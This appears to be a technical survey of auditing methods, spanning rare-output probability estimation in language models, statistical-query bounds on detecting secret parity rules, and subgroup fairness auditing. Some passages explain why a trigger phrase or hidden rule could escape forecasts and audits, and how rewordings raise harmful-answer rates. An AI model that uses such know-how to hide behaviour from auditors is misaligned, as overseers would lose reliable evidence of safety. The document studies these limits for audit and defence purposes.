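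Angell and colleagues made harmful answers common by building an unsafe version of each model. They did this by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes the model toward complying. They then sampled from this version and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original model gives harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough, whereas 500 ordinary samples have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights.

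An accurate estimate for one request may not hold for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An auditor who tested only the original would have badly underestimated the risk from people who phrase the question differently.

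Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched over inputs to estimate how often language models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token when given random strings of tokens. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model for each of eight input distributions. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

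Their importance sampling methods favored inputs likely to produce the target token. To find these inputs, the methods used gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the target token's score. These methods gave the best estimates, much better than those from ordinary sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a related approach for models that are right 99.999% of the time. Its method uses a small number of runs to learn which inputs tend to cause failures, then concentrates sampling on those inputs.

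Importance sampling over inputs fails when the search can't find inputs that produce the behavior. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a string of 256 bits that looks random, and finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so a search would give an estimate of zero. Yet treating the hash as random gives an easy estimate of $2^{-256}$. The problem also arises in ordinary models. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, on the same benchmark, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. An auditor could easily mistake such a zero for evidence of safety.

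### Extrapolating from near misses

For this reason Wu and Hilton also tried methods that need no example of the rare output. One method takes the model's activations just before it chooses a token and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the combinations would produce the target token. In this way, 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This method did better than ordinary sampling but not better than importance sampling.

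Uncorrelated parts may still be dependent, so recombining them can create activations that the model would almost never have. Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which moves activations toward the target in stages, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It may also find activations that no actual text would produce, and Parulekar and Liu tested it only on the same small models. They present the estimates as diagnostic evidence that needs checking against real inputs.

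*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) avoids sampling in some simple networks by calculating how the statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. In wide networks with random weights, this was the most accurate method tested for events with a probability below one divided by the number of samples. For these events, ordinary sampling was less accurate than always estimating zero. The result doesn't cover trained language models.

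Auditors can estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into stages, even without access to the model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write extremely long replies. They sent random prompts, kept those whose replies exceeded a length threshold, generated variations of them, and repeated the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each threshold, the probability of passing six is about one in a million. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts were strings of tokens from an artificial distribution, and they say their probabilities don't estimate how often users would see the behavior.

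Forecasting starts from queries that resemble real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first measure the probability $p$ that each test query produces the bad behavior, then convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the share $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ should follow

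$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b .$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extends the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

Jones and colleagues used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output in larger sets. The queries asked for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, they came that close 72% of the time, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. For efficiency, most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output. All of them drew the smaller and larger sets from the same distribution.

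Forecasts and staged searches both depend on near misses. For example, reply length can grow gradually from one prompt to the next, and if one request succeeds once in a thousand attempts, another might succeed once in ten. But a trigger phrase that switches a behavior from never to always may produce no near misses. Unless the test queries included the phrase, the ten highest scores and the forecast based on them would be the same as for a clean model.

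## Decisions that depend on a secret combination of features

A behavior can affect every input and still leave all the ordinary averages unchanged. Suppose a lender's model sees 40 yes-or-no attributes of each applicant, such as whether the applicant rents or has a car loan. Someone has picked a secret subset of these attributes, and the model approves an applicant exactly when an even number of attributes in the subset are "yes". Mathematicians call this rule a parity.

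The auditor tests the model on synthetic applicants, setting each attribute to "yes" or "no" by an independent coin flip. The clean model in this example also decides by coin flip, as a lender might if it couldn't fund every qualified applicant. Both models approve half of all applicants. If the secret subset has at least two attributes, both also approve half of the renters and half of the non-renters. This is because each applicant can be paired with a twin who differs only in one secret attribute other than renting, such as the car loan. The twins are either both renters or both non-renters, and the parity model approves exactly one of them, so it approves half of each group.

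The pairing works for any group defined without the car loan. If the subset has 20 attributes, an auditor can break down the approvals by 19 of them at once and find an approval rate of one half in each of the 524,288 groups. The same structure can hide discrimination in a table of hiring rates with only two attributes in the subset.

### How many queries it takes

Let $x_i$ be 1 if attribute $i$ is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and write a decision as $y = +1$ for approval and $-1$ for rejection. The parity of a subset $S$ is

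$$\chi_S(x) = (-1)^{\sum_{i\in S} x_i}.$$

There are $2^{40}$ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. The correlation of two decision rules is the average of their product, which is the share of applicants on whom they agree minus the share on whom they disagree. Any two different parities have a correlation of zero, because multiplying $\chi_S$ by $\chi_T$ cancels the attributes that the subsets share and leaves the parity of the attributes that are in only one of them, which is +1 half the time and -1 the other half.

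Reyzin defines the SQ dimension of a family of functions as the largest $d$ for which the family contains $d$ functions whose pairwise correlations are all between $-1/d$ and $1/d$. The family of parities on 40 attributes has SQ dimension $2^{40}$.

The lower bound on queries follows from a short calculation. Statistical-query papers usually let scores run from −1 to 1, and any such score splits into two parts:

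$$q(x,y) = a(x) + y\,b(x),\qquad a(x)=\tfrac{q(x,1)+q(x,-1)}{2},\qquad b(x)=\tfrac{q(x,1)-q(x,-1)}{2}.$$

The first part, $a$, does not depend on the decision $y$. The clean model decides by coin flip, so $y$ averages to zero for every applicant and the average score is $\mathbf{E}[a]$. The parity model's average score is $\mathbf{E}[a] + \mathbf{E}[b\,\chi_S]$. An auditor can therefore use a query to detect the parity only through the correlation $\hat b(S) = \mathbf{E}[b\,\chi_S]$.

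There are as many parities as there are possible applicants, and the parities are uncorrelated, so every function of the 40 attributes is a weighted sum of parities. The weights for $b$ are the correlations $\hat b(S)$, and Parseval's identity gives

$$\sum_S \hat b(S)^2 = \mathbf{E}[b^2] \le 1 .$$

If $N$ of these correlations are at least $\tau$ in absolute value, their squares add up to at least $N\tau^2$. Hence $N \le 1/\tau^2$.

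Now let the oracle answer every query with the clean average $\mathbf{E}[a]$ whenever the tolerance allows it. That answer rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ parities. It also doesn't depend on $S$, so the auditor gains nothing by basing later queries on earlier answers. After $k$ queries the auditor has ruled out at most $k/\tau^2$ parities. To be sure of detecting the parity model whatever the subset is, the auditor needs

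$$k \ge \tau^2\, 2^{40}.$$

At a tolerance of 0.01, one query rules out at most 10,000 parities, so the auditor needs about 110 million queries. An auditor who makes a million queries has less than a 1% chance of detecting a subset chosen at random. For scores between 0 and 1, $b$ is at most half as large, so at the same tolerance one query rules out at most 2,500 parities and the auditor needs about 440 million queries.

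The auditor's difficulty is that almost every query is about the wrong subset of features, not that data is scarce. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 440,000 recorded decisions would be enough to answer 110 million queries fixed in advance, with a 5% risk that any answer is off by more than 0.01.

Other families contain functions that are only nearly uncorrelated, and Reyzin gives a short proof for them, due to Balázs Szörényi. Let $f_1,\dots,f_d$ have pairwise correlations of at most $1/d$, and let $A$ be the set of those whose correlation with $b$ is at least $\tau$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

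$$(|A|\,\tau)^2 \le \Big(\mathbf{E}\Big[b\sum_{i\in A} f_i\Big]\Big)^2 \le \mathbf{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in A} f_i\Big)^2\Big] \le |A| + \frac{|A|^2}{d}.$$

If $d\tau^2 > 1$, this rearranges to $|A| \le d/(d\tau^2-1)$. The same bound holds for correlations of $-\tau$ or below, so each query rules out at most twice that many functions. The auditor therefore needs at least $(d\tau^2-1)/2$ queries. For the loan model, this general bound is 55 million queries, half the bound from Parseval's identity.

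Whether an auditor can identify the secret subset depends on how many subsets are possible. If the auditor knows that the subset has exactly three attributes, there are only 9,880 candidates, and the auditor can check how often the model's decisions match the parity of each one. The match rate is 100% for the right subset and 50% for all the others, so a little over 100 recorded decisions are enough to tell them apart.

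There are about 848 million subsets of ten attributes, so an auditor needs at least 85,000 queries at a tolerance of 0.01. An ordinary decision tree with 1,023 branching points can compute such a parity by checking the ten attributes in turn. Reyzin uses trees of this kind to show that no feasible number of statistical queries is enough to learn decision trees in general.

### Fifty decisions, or 41 chosen applicants

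An auditor who sees individual decisions can find the subset with school algebra. Let $s_i$ be 1 if attribute $i$ is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Each decision then gives one equation,

$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_{40}x_{40} = 0 \text{ or } 1 \pmod 2,$$

with 0 for an approval and 1 for a rejection. Suppose the model approves an applicant whose only "yes" is on attribute 2, and rejects one with "yes" on attributes 1 and 2 only. The first decision shows that attribute 2 is not in the subset. Adding the two equations shows that attribute 1 is.

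Gaussian elimination does this for all 40 unknowns. Fifty random applicants are enough to determine the whole subset with a probability of about 99.9%. They are also usually enough to distinguish a parity from coin flips. At most $2^{40}$ of the $2^{50}$ possible lists of 50 decisions fit some parity, so coin flips would pass as one with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

Elimination works because it adds up equations from different applicants, while a statistical query scores one applicant at a time. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman prove a limit on queries that score several examples together. If the number of examples per query grows only as the logarithm of the number of attributes, efficient algorithms can use these queries to predict better than chance only where they could also do so with single-example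 queries. A judge who compares two or three loan files at a time would therefore have little advantage over one who scores each file separately.

The auditor can find the subset with queries that each cover 40 applicants. For each attribute, the auditor asks how often the equations from 40 random applicants have a unique solution that puts the attribute in the subset. The answer is about 29% if the attribute is in the subset and zero otherwise.

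Individual decisions help the auditor only if the auditor's method combines them in this way. According to Reyzin, nearly all common learning methods have versions that need only statistical queries, including a noisy form of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The few exceptions are variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing. An auditor who trains a network on the loan decisions with this noisy form of gradient descent faces the same bound on queries as if the lender had released only averages.

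The problem is easier still if the auditor can choose the inputs. The auditor submits one applicant, then 40 copies that each differ from the original in one attribute. The decision changes exactly when the changed attribute is in the subset. To check that the decisions aren't random, the auditor then predicts them for ten new applicants. Coin flips would match all ten predictions with probability 1 in 1,024.

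An auditor who can choose the distribution of applicants can identify the subset from averages alone. Suppose each attribute has a 1 in 40 chance of being "yes", and the subset has 20 attributes. The model then approves about 68% of all applicants, but only 31% of those with a "yes" on any given attribute in the subset. The approval rate stays at 68% for those with a "yes" on an attribute outside the subset. The lower bound of 110 million queries holds for applicants whose attributes are independent coin flips. Real applicants don't fit that description, so an audit of them may reveal more.

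### Noisy decisions

Suppose the model departs from its parity at random in 10% of cases. This makes little difference to an auditor who sees only averages, since every correlation with the parity shrinks by a fifth and the search is about as hard as before. For Gaussian elimination the noise is ruinous, because one wrong decision corrupts every sum that includes it. Blum and colleagues show that if each decision is wrong with probability $\eta$, the sum of $s$ decisions is right with probability

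$$\frac12 + \frac12(1-2\eta)^s .$$

Solving for one unknown among 40 typically means adding about 20 equations. With 10% noise, the result is right 50.6% of the time.

Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise (LPN). The decisions still contain enough information to identify the right subset. With 200 decisions, the right subset matches about 180, and the chance that any wrong subset matches as many as 160 is below 1 in 10,000. Finding the right subset is feasible with 40 attributes. A computer can check all 1.1 trillion subsets, or repeatedly solve 40 equations picked at random until it gets a batch without errors. About 1.5% of batches have no errors. With 500 attributes, neither method is practical, because the number of subsets has 151 digits and fewer than one batch in $10^{22}$ is free of errors.

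Blum and colleagues found a faster method that uses more data to keep the sums short. For the loan model, an auditor would divide the 40 attributes into four blocks of ten and start with 4,096 recorded decisions.

1. Sort the applicants into groups that agree on the last ten attributes. There are at most 1,024 groups.
2. In each group, pick one applicant, add its equation to each of the others, and discard it. The last ten attributes cancel.
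3. Repeat for the next two blocks.

At least 1,024 equations remain. Each is the sum of eight original ones and involves only the first ten attributes. There is about a 63% chance that one of them involves the first attribute alone, in which case it indicates whether that attribute is in the subset. With 10% noise, this answer is right 58.4% of the time, so the auditor repeats the procedure several hundred times with fresh decisions and takes a majority vote to get a reliable answer. The auditor then does the same for the other attributes.

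For $n$ attributes, the method takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and data, which is slightly faster than trying all $2^n$ subsets. A 2005 method by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs only slightly more than $n$ decisions but takes longer, $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. Kothari, Lin and Manohar note in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) that these two results remain the best known after more than 20 years.

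*Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks* (2023) cites a proof that telling noisy parities from random decisions is as hard as finding the secret subset, so an auditor who only wants to know whether there is a parity has no easier task. If finding the subset is hard, a noisy parity over enough attributes would be hidden even from an auditor who sees individual decisions. That hardness is unproved, though cryptographers have built encryption schemes that assume it. The bound on statistical queries needs no such assumption, but *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) points out that the bound doesn't cover methods like that of Blum and colleagues, which slightly beats it.

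The lender may instead want proof that no parity explains the model's decisions, which an unsuccessful search doesn't provide. Kothari and colleagues gave the first method for producing such a proof that is faster than checking every subset. It takes any list of applicants and decisions and computes an upper limit on the share of decisions that any parity could match. The limit is always valid, and if the decisions are coin flips, it is very likely to be close to one half.

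Kothari and colleagues also sort applicants into groups block by block, but they use groups of equal size and add together every pair within each group. A parity that matched the original decisions better than chance by a margin of $\varepsilon$ would match the sums better than chance by a margin of order $\varepsilon^2$. Once every attribute has cancelled, all parities make the same prediction, so the balance of approvals and rejections among the sums limits how large the original margin could have been. The method works for any set of applicants, provided the decisions are random.

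### Chosen inputs despite the noise

An auditor who can choose the inputs can still find the subset when the decisions are noisy. The auditor submits random pairs of applicants who differ in a single attribute. With 10% noise, the two decisions differ in 82% of pairs if the attribute is in the subset and in 18% if it isn't. Testing 31 pairs for each attribute takes 2,480 applicants and identifies the whole subset with a probability above 99%.

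This simple test can fail if the model departs from the parity more often and the departures follow a pattern. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, published in 1989, handles that case. According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, it finds every parity that agrees with the model on at least a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of inputs. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour later extended it to functions that correlate with several parities at once, according to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016).

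The algorithm finds the subset one attribute at a time. The correlations $\hat f(S)$ between the model $f$ and the parities are its Fourier coefficients, and by Parseval's identity their squares sum to 1. The auditor first splits the subsets into those that contain attribute 1 and those that don't, and estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each half. A half with too small a sum can't contain a parity that correlates well with the model, so the auditor discards it. The auditor then splits what remains by attribute 2, and so on.

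Estimating these sums requires chosen inputs. Write an applicant as $(x,z)$, where $x$ holds the first $k$ attributes and $z$ the rest, and let $U$ be a subset of the first $k$. The squares for all the subsets that match $U$ on those attributes add up to

$$\mathbf{E}\big[f(x,z)\,f(x',z)\,\chi_U(x)\,\chi_U(x')\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent and the two applicants share the same $z$. Random applicants almost never share 39 attributes, but an auditor can easily write two who do. The estimate is itself an average, taken over pairs.

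If the auditor keeps only groups with a sum of at least $\theta^2$, at most $1/\theta^2$ groups can remain after any step. For the loan model with 10% noise, the secret parity's squared correlation is 0.64, so at a threshold of one half only one group remains after each of the 40 steps. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) puts the number of inputs at order $n\log n$ for a fixed threshold and error probability.

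*Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied the algorithm, with between 10 and 800 queries, to three blocks of TurboAE, a neural network trained to encode messages so that they survive transmission errors. The estimate for one block settled quickly, probably because that block computes a parity.

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) builds a fairness audit on the same algorithm. The audit estimates group fairness, which compares approval rates between groups, and individual fairness, which measures how often a decision changes when the auditor swaps an applicant for a similar one. If the parity model's subset contains at least two attributes, approval rates are equal between groups defined by any single attribute, but changing any one attribute in the subset always reverses the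 decision. The audit computes both measures from the model's largest Fourier coefficients, and in the paper's experiments its estimates were more accurate than those of existing auditors.

Choosing inputs also helps with simple models of text. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) considers hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving at random between unseen states. Learning them from random samples is computationally hard in general. But if the learner can choose how a text begins and sample its continuation, a known algorithm learns many of these models efficiently.

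### Logs randomized on each user's device

Auditors who receive individual records can usually do more than those who receive averages. In one practical setting they can't, because each user's device randomizes the record before sending anything. This is local differential privacy. It requires that for any two records $u$ and $u'$ and any message $w$,

$$\Pr[R(u)=w] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(u')=w],$$

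where $R$ is the device's randomizing procedure and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. The idea comes from surveys. Stanley Warner proposed asking people to answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with a probability of 2/3 and falsely with a probability of 1/3, so that no single answer is incriminating. If a share $r$ of the answers is "yes", the true share is about $3r-1$. In this scheme $e^\varepsilon$ is 2.

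*What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) proved that an auditor who gets such messages has the same power as one who asks statistical queries, up to polynomial factors. One direction is straightforward, because the auditor can answer a query by having each device compute the score for its own record and add noise, then averaging the results. With Warner's method, a yes-or-no query needs nine times as many users as it would without privacy to guarantee the same accuracy.

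Conversely, an auditor who can only ask statistical queries can produce realistic messages without contacting any device. The auditor runs the randomizing procedure on a made-up record to get a candidate message. The privacy guarantee ensures that real users' devices send that message as often as the procedure would produce it from the made-up record, to within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The auditor estimates how often they send it with a single statistical query, which averages the probability that each user's device would send the message. The auditor then divides that estimate by the probability that the made-up record would produce the message, and keeps the candidate with a probability proportional to the result. If the candidate is rejected, the auditor tries a new one, needing at most $2e^{\varepsilon}$ attempts on average. The resulting messages have almost the same distribution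 as the real ones, so the auditor can use statistical queries to reach any conclusion the logs would support.

The lower bound for parities therefore applies to these logs, but the polynomial factors weaken it. With Warner's probabilities and a 10% allowance for simulation error, the combined bounds show only that an auditor of the 40-attribute loan model needs at least about 200 users. With 200 attributes, the minimum is above $10^{18}$.

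The limit comes from where the noise is added. A trusted party that collects the true records can protect privacy with far fewer users. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a parity in this setting, adding randomness only after all the records are collected. According to *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* (2020), the number of users needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes with a trusted party, and exponentially without one.

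The exponential bound also assumes that each user contributes only one decision. *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2021) shows that if each user's device holds on the order of $d^3$ decisions, where $d$ is the number of attributes, the number of users needed is only proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$. A device with that many decisions can work out the subset by itself, so the auditor only has to learn which subset most devices found.

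### Why a second round of questions matters

When fresh users answer each question, an auditor can safely base later questions on earlier answers, which can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Adapting the questions did not help in the search for the loan model's parity, because the oracle's answers contained no information about the subset. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed a problem called masked parity in which the first answers do help.

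Suppose the lender uses two application forms equally often. On the long form, the model decides by either the parity of its secret subset or the opposite of that parity, and the auditor wants to know which. The short form contains the index of one of the 40 attributes, chosen at random, and the model rejects the application exactly when that attribute is in the subset.

An auditor with two rounds needs 41 queries. In the first round, the auditor asks, for each attribute, how often an application is a short form that carries that attribute's number and gets rejected. The answer is 1 in 80 if the attribute is in the subset and zero otherwise, so a tolerance of 1/161 is enough to distinguish the two cases. The auditor then knows the subset and, in the second round, asks how often the long-form decisions contradict the subset's parity. The answer is either zero or one half.

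An auditor who has to send all the queries at once can't use the answers about short forms to design the query about long ones. Only the long forms show whether the model reverses its parity, and a query can detect this only if it correlates with the secret parity. By Parseval's identity, at a tolerance of 1/161, each query correlates strongly enough with at most about 6,500 subsets, so the auditor would need about 170 million queries to be sure of an answer. A single round is still enough to correctly predict all of the short-form decisions and half of the others, or three-quarters overall.

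Daniely and Feldman (2018), in *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation*, report that the large systems then in use usually asked only one round of questions, because waiting for devices to reply is slow. They call masked parity artificial, but they also prove a similar result for a much more ordinary rule, the linear separator, which adds up points for each attribute and compares the total with a cutoff, as a credit score does. If the method has to work for any population of applicants, the number of users needed to learn such a rule grows exponentially with the number of attributes in one round, but only polynomially with several rounds.

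## Discrimination against unlisted subgroups

An audit that compares hiring rates by race and by sex separately can miss discrimination against people of a particular race and sex. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued the company over a seniority system that worked against Black women hired after 1970. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) recount in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* that the evidence revealed no sex discrimination, and that the court refused to let the women sue specifically on behalf of Black women. The judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

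Hsu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up company that hires only Black men and white women, 50 of each. Suppose that 50 people applied from each combination of race and sex:

| Group | Applied | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 50 | 50 |
| Black women | 50 | 0 |
| White men | 50 | 0 |
| White women | 50 | 50 |

Suppose a company hires half the men, half the women, half the Black applicants and half the white applicants, but no Black women or white men. This parity rule involves only two attributes, so anyone who tabulates hiring by race and sex together can see it. An auditor with dozens of attributes has to work out which ones to combine.

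### Scoring a group

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed a measure called statistical parity subgroup fairness. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the decision rule accepts applicant $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The unfairness of the rule to a group $g$ is the group's share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall one:

$$u(g) = \Pr[x\in g]\cdot\Big|\Pr[c(x)=1]-\Pr[c(x)=1\mid x\in g]\Big| .$$

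In the hiring example, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.125. The score for men as a whole is zero.

The auditor has to decide in advance which kinds of group to consider, because any imperfect rule is unfair to at least one set of people, the ones it misjudges. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of groups that can all be described in the same simple form, such as a list of required attributes, and call a rule $\gamma$-unfair if some group in the class scores more than $\gamma$.

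The measure weights groups by size because sampling error is worse for small groups, but this also gives a small group a low score even when it is severely mistreated. If a lender accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the group's score is only 0.005. The loan model with a secret subset of 20 attributes is almost perfectly fair by this measure. Among groups defined by a list of attributes, only those that specify all 20 secret attributes have an acceptance rate other than one half. Each contains fewer than one applicant in a million and scores about 0.0000005.

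An auditor can check a named group with only three averages, since $u(g)$ is the absolute difference between $\Pr[c=1]\Pr[g]$ and $\Pr[c=1 \text{ and } g]$. But with 40 yes-or-no attributes, a group's description can require a "yes" on each attribute, require a "no", or ignore it, which gives $3^{40}$ groups, or about 12 billion billion. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 238,000 records are enough to estimate the share of applicants who belong to a group and were accepted, for all these groups at once, to within one percentage point and with a 5% risk of any larger error. However, a computer that checked a million groups a second would need about 385,000 years to check them all. Kearns and colleagues find more generally that the obstacle is computation rather than the amount of data required, which is modest.

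### Finding a group is learning to predict

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group without checking them all is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory. An agnostic learner receives labelled examples and a class of rules, none of which has to fit the labels well, and looks for the rule with the fewest errors. In the weak version, if some rule in the class beats guessing by a margin $\varepsilon$, the learner only has to find one that beats guessing by some smaller margin.

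The link is that membership of a group can serve as a prediction of the decision. Let $g(x)$ be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. If the decision rule accepts exactly half of all applicants, then

$$\Big|\Pr[g(x)=c(x)]-\tfrac12\Big| = 2\,u(g).$$

In the hiring example, someone who predicts that the company rejects Black women and hires everybody else is correct for 150 of the 200 applicants, or 75%. That is 25 percentage points better than guessing, and this improvement of 0.25 is twice the group's score of 0.125.

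An auditor can therefore train a good learning algorithm to predict the decisions from the protected attributes. If the resulting rule predicts better than guessing, it identifies a group that the company treats differently. The auditor doesn't need to see the other information the company used, or even know about it.

Conversely, someone with an efficient auditing algorithm could use it to solve learning problems by presenting the labels as if they were a company's decisions. Membership in the group the algorithm found, or non-membership, would predict the labels better than chance. Auditing a class of groups is therefore at least as hard as weakly learning that class.

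Computer scientists have shown, under standard assumptions, that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case even for simple classes. Kearns and colleagues conclude that the same is true of auditing. For some populations, no polynomial-time auditor always succeeds, whether the groups are defined by a list of required attributes or by a weighted sum with a cutoff.

The formula above works only when the acceptance rate is one half. If a lender accepts only 10% of applicants, predicting that it rejects everyone is right 90% of the time but identifies no group. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by searching among groups of one size at a time. For a fixed size, a group's unfairness depends only on how well membership predicts the decisions. If the auditor tries sizes in steps of one percentage point, the worst score found is at most 0.02 below the true worst, apart from the learner's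 error.

### An auditor built from regression

People train useful classifiers despite worst-case hardness, and Kearns and colleagues expected that ordinary learning methods would often work for auditing too. They built an auditor from linear regression and tried it on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities, each described by 122 features. They treated 18 features as protected, mostly measures of race, such as the racial makeup of the residents and of the police force. The model had to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime.

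The experiment compared false positive rates, meaning how often the model wrongly labelled a low-crime community as high-crime. The auditor fitted a regression to the low-crime communities, predicting the model's decisions from the 18 protected features. It then used the regression's weights to define a group, made up of communities whose weighted sum of those features passed a cutoff. If the group's score exceeded the permitted level, the learner added a penalty for it and trained a new model. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

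Always predicting low crime gives an error of about 30%. The final models ranged from 21% error with no unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean, for example, that the low-crime communities in some group make up a quarter of the dataset and have a false positive rate 10 points away from the overall rate. All these figures come from the models' training data.

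"No unfairness" here means that the regression found none. If an auditor finds an unfairly treated group, anybody can check the finding by computing a few averages on fresh applicants. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. Hsu and colleagues point out that linear regression is not guaranteed to find the worst group. They also warn against treating an optimization program's failure to find a group as proof of fairness, because commercial solvers gain some of their speed from shortcuts that can make them miss solutions.

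### Groups cut out by a hyperplane

Guarantees are possible if the auditor can assume something about the population. Hsu and colleagues assume that each applicant has $d$ features, which are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The groups are halfspaces. A halfspace contains everyone whose weighted sum of features exceeds a cutoff:

$$v_1x_1+\dots+v_dx_d > t .$$

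The group is everyone on one side of a hyperplane. If $t=0$, the hyperplane passes through the origin and the group contains exactly half of the population.

Several efficient algorithms learn halfspaces in such data, but many have guarantees that are useless for auditing. For example, a learner's error might be guaranteed to be at most twice that of the best rule. If the best rule is wrong 45% of the time, this guarantee allows an error of 90%, which is no help in detecting unfairness. Hsu and colleagues needed a learner whose error exceeds the best possible by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and one exists for hyperplanes through the origin. They used it to build the first auditor for this problem that has a guarantee and runs in polynomial time at any fixed accuracy.

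The number of samples the algorithm needs rises steeply with accuracy. For $d$ features, it is of order $d^{\,\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$. If the exponent were simply $1/\varepsilon$, an audit of 100 features with $\varepsilon=0.1$ would take $10^{20}$ samples. Hsu and colleagues cite tests that let the auditor check whether the data have the properties such algorithms rely on, instead of assuming that the data follow bell curves. If the data pass these tests and the audit finds no badly treated halfspace, the auditor has a guarantee that none exists, up to the stated accuracy.

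Hsu and colleagues proved a hardness result for auditing general halfspaces, which are subgroups that lie on one side of a hyperplane. For example, one lender might compute a secret weighted sum of each applicant's features and add a little noise. It divides the number line into narrow bands of equal width and accepts applicants whose totals fall in every other band. A second lender decides by coin flip, so it is perfectly fair to every halfspace. No polynomial-time auditor can tell the two lenders apart if learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of telling noisy linear equations with a secret solution from random ones, and the proof uses a version with real-valued data.

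The banded lender is unfair to at least one halfspace. Any accepting band defines two overlapping halfspaces, one containing everyone above the band's lower edge and the other containing everyone below its upper edge. Adding the two together counts everyone in the population once and the people in the band a second time. The lender accepts half of the population but nearly everyone in the band, so counting the band twice raises the combined acceptance rate above one half. At least one of the two halfspaces must therefore have an acceptance rate above one half.

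An auditor who could determine whether a wronged group exists, without identifying it, could tell the lenders apart. So no polynomial-time auditor can determine even whether such a group exists.

At least one of the two hyperplanes in this argument misses the origin, so the proof doesn't cover groups that contain exactly half of the population. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) covers these groups with the same banded lender, using the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to the secret direction. A bell curve is highest in the middle, so on the positive side each accepting band holds slightly more people than the rejecting band just beyond it, and these small surpluses add up. If each band is a tenth of a standard deviation wide and there is no noise, the lender accepts about 52% of people on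 the positive side and 48% on the other.

Huang and Juba conclude that no polynomial-time auditor can always find a halfspace through the origin whose score is within

$$\frac{1}{(\log d)^{1/2+c}}$$

of the worst one, for any constant $c>0$. Nor can it guarantee a score that is even a fraction $1/d^{\,k}$ of the worst, for any fixed power $k$. Both results assume that LWE is sub-exponentially hard, which roughly means that no algorithm solves it in much less than exponential time. Huang and Juba note that the fastest known algorithm for the lattice problem behind LWE takes exponential time.

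### Why the scheme and the hardness result agree

Huang and Juba's theorem is compatible with the efficient scheme for the same groups because the two concern different levels of accuracy. The scheme runs in polynomial time when $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as the number of features grows. To reach the theorem's error, which shrinks as the number of features grows, the scheme would need an ever larger exponent, and its running time would no longer be polynomial.

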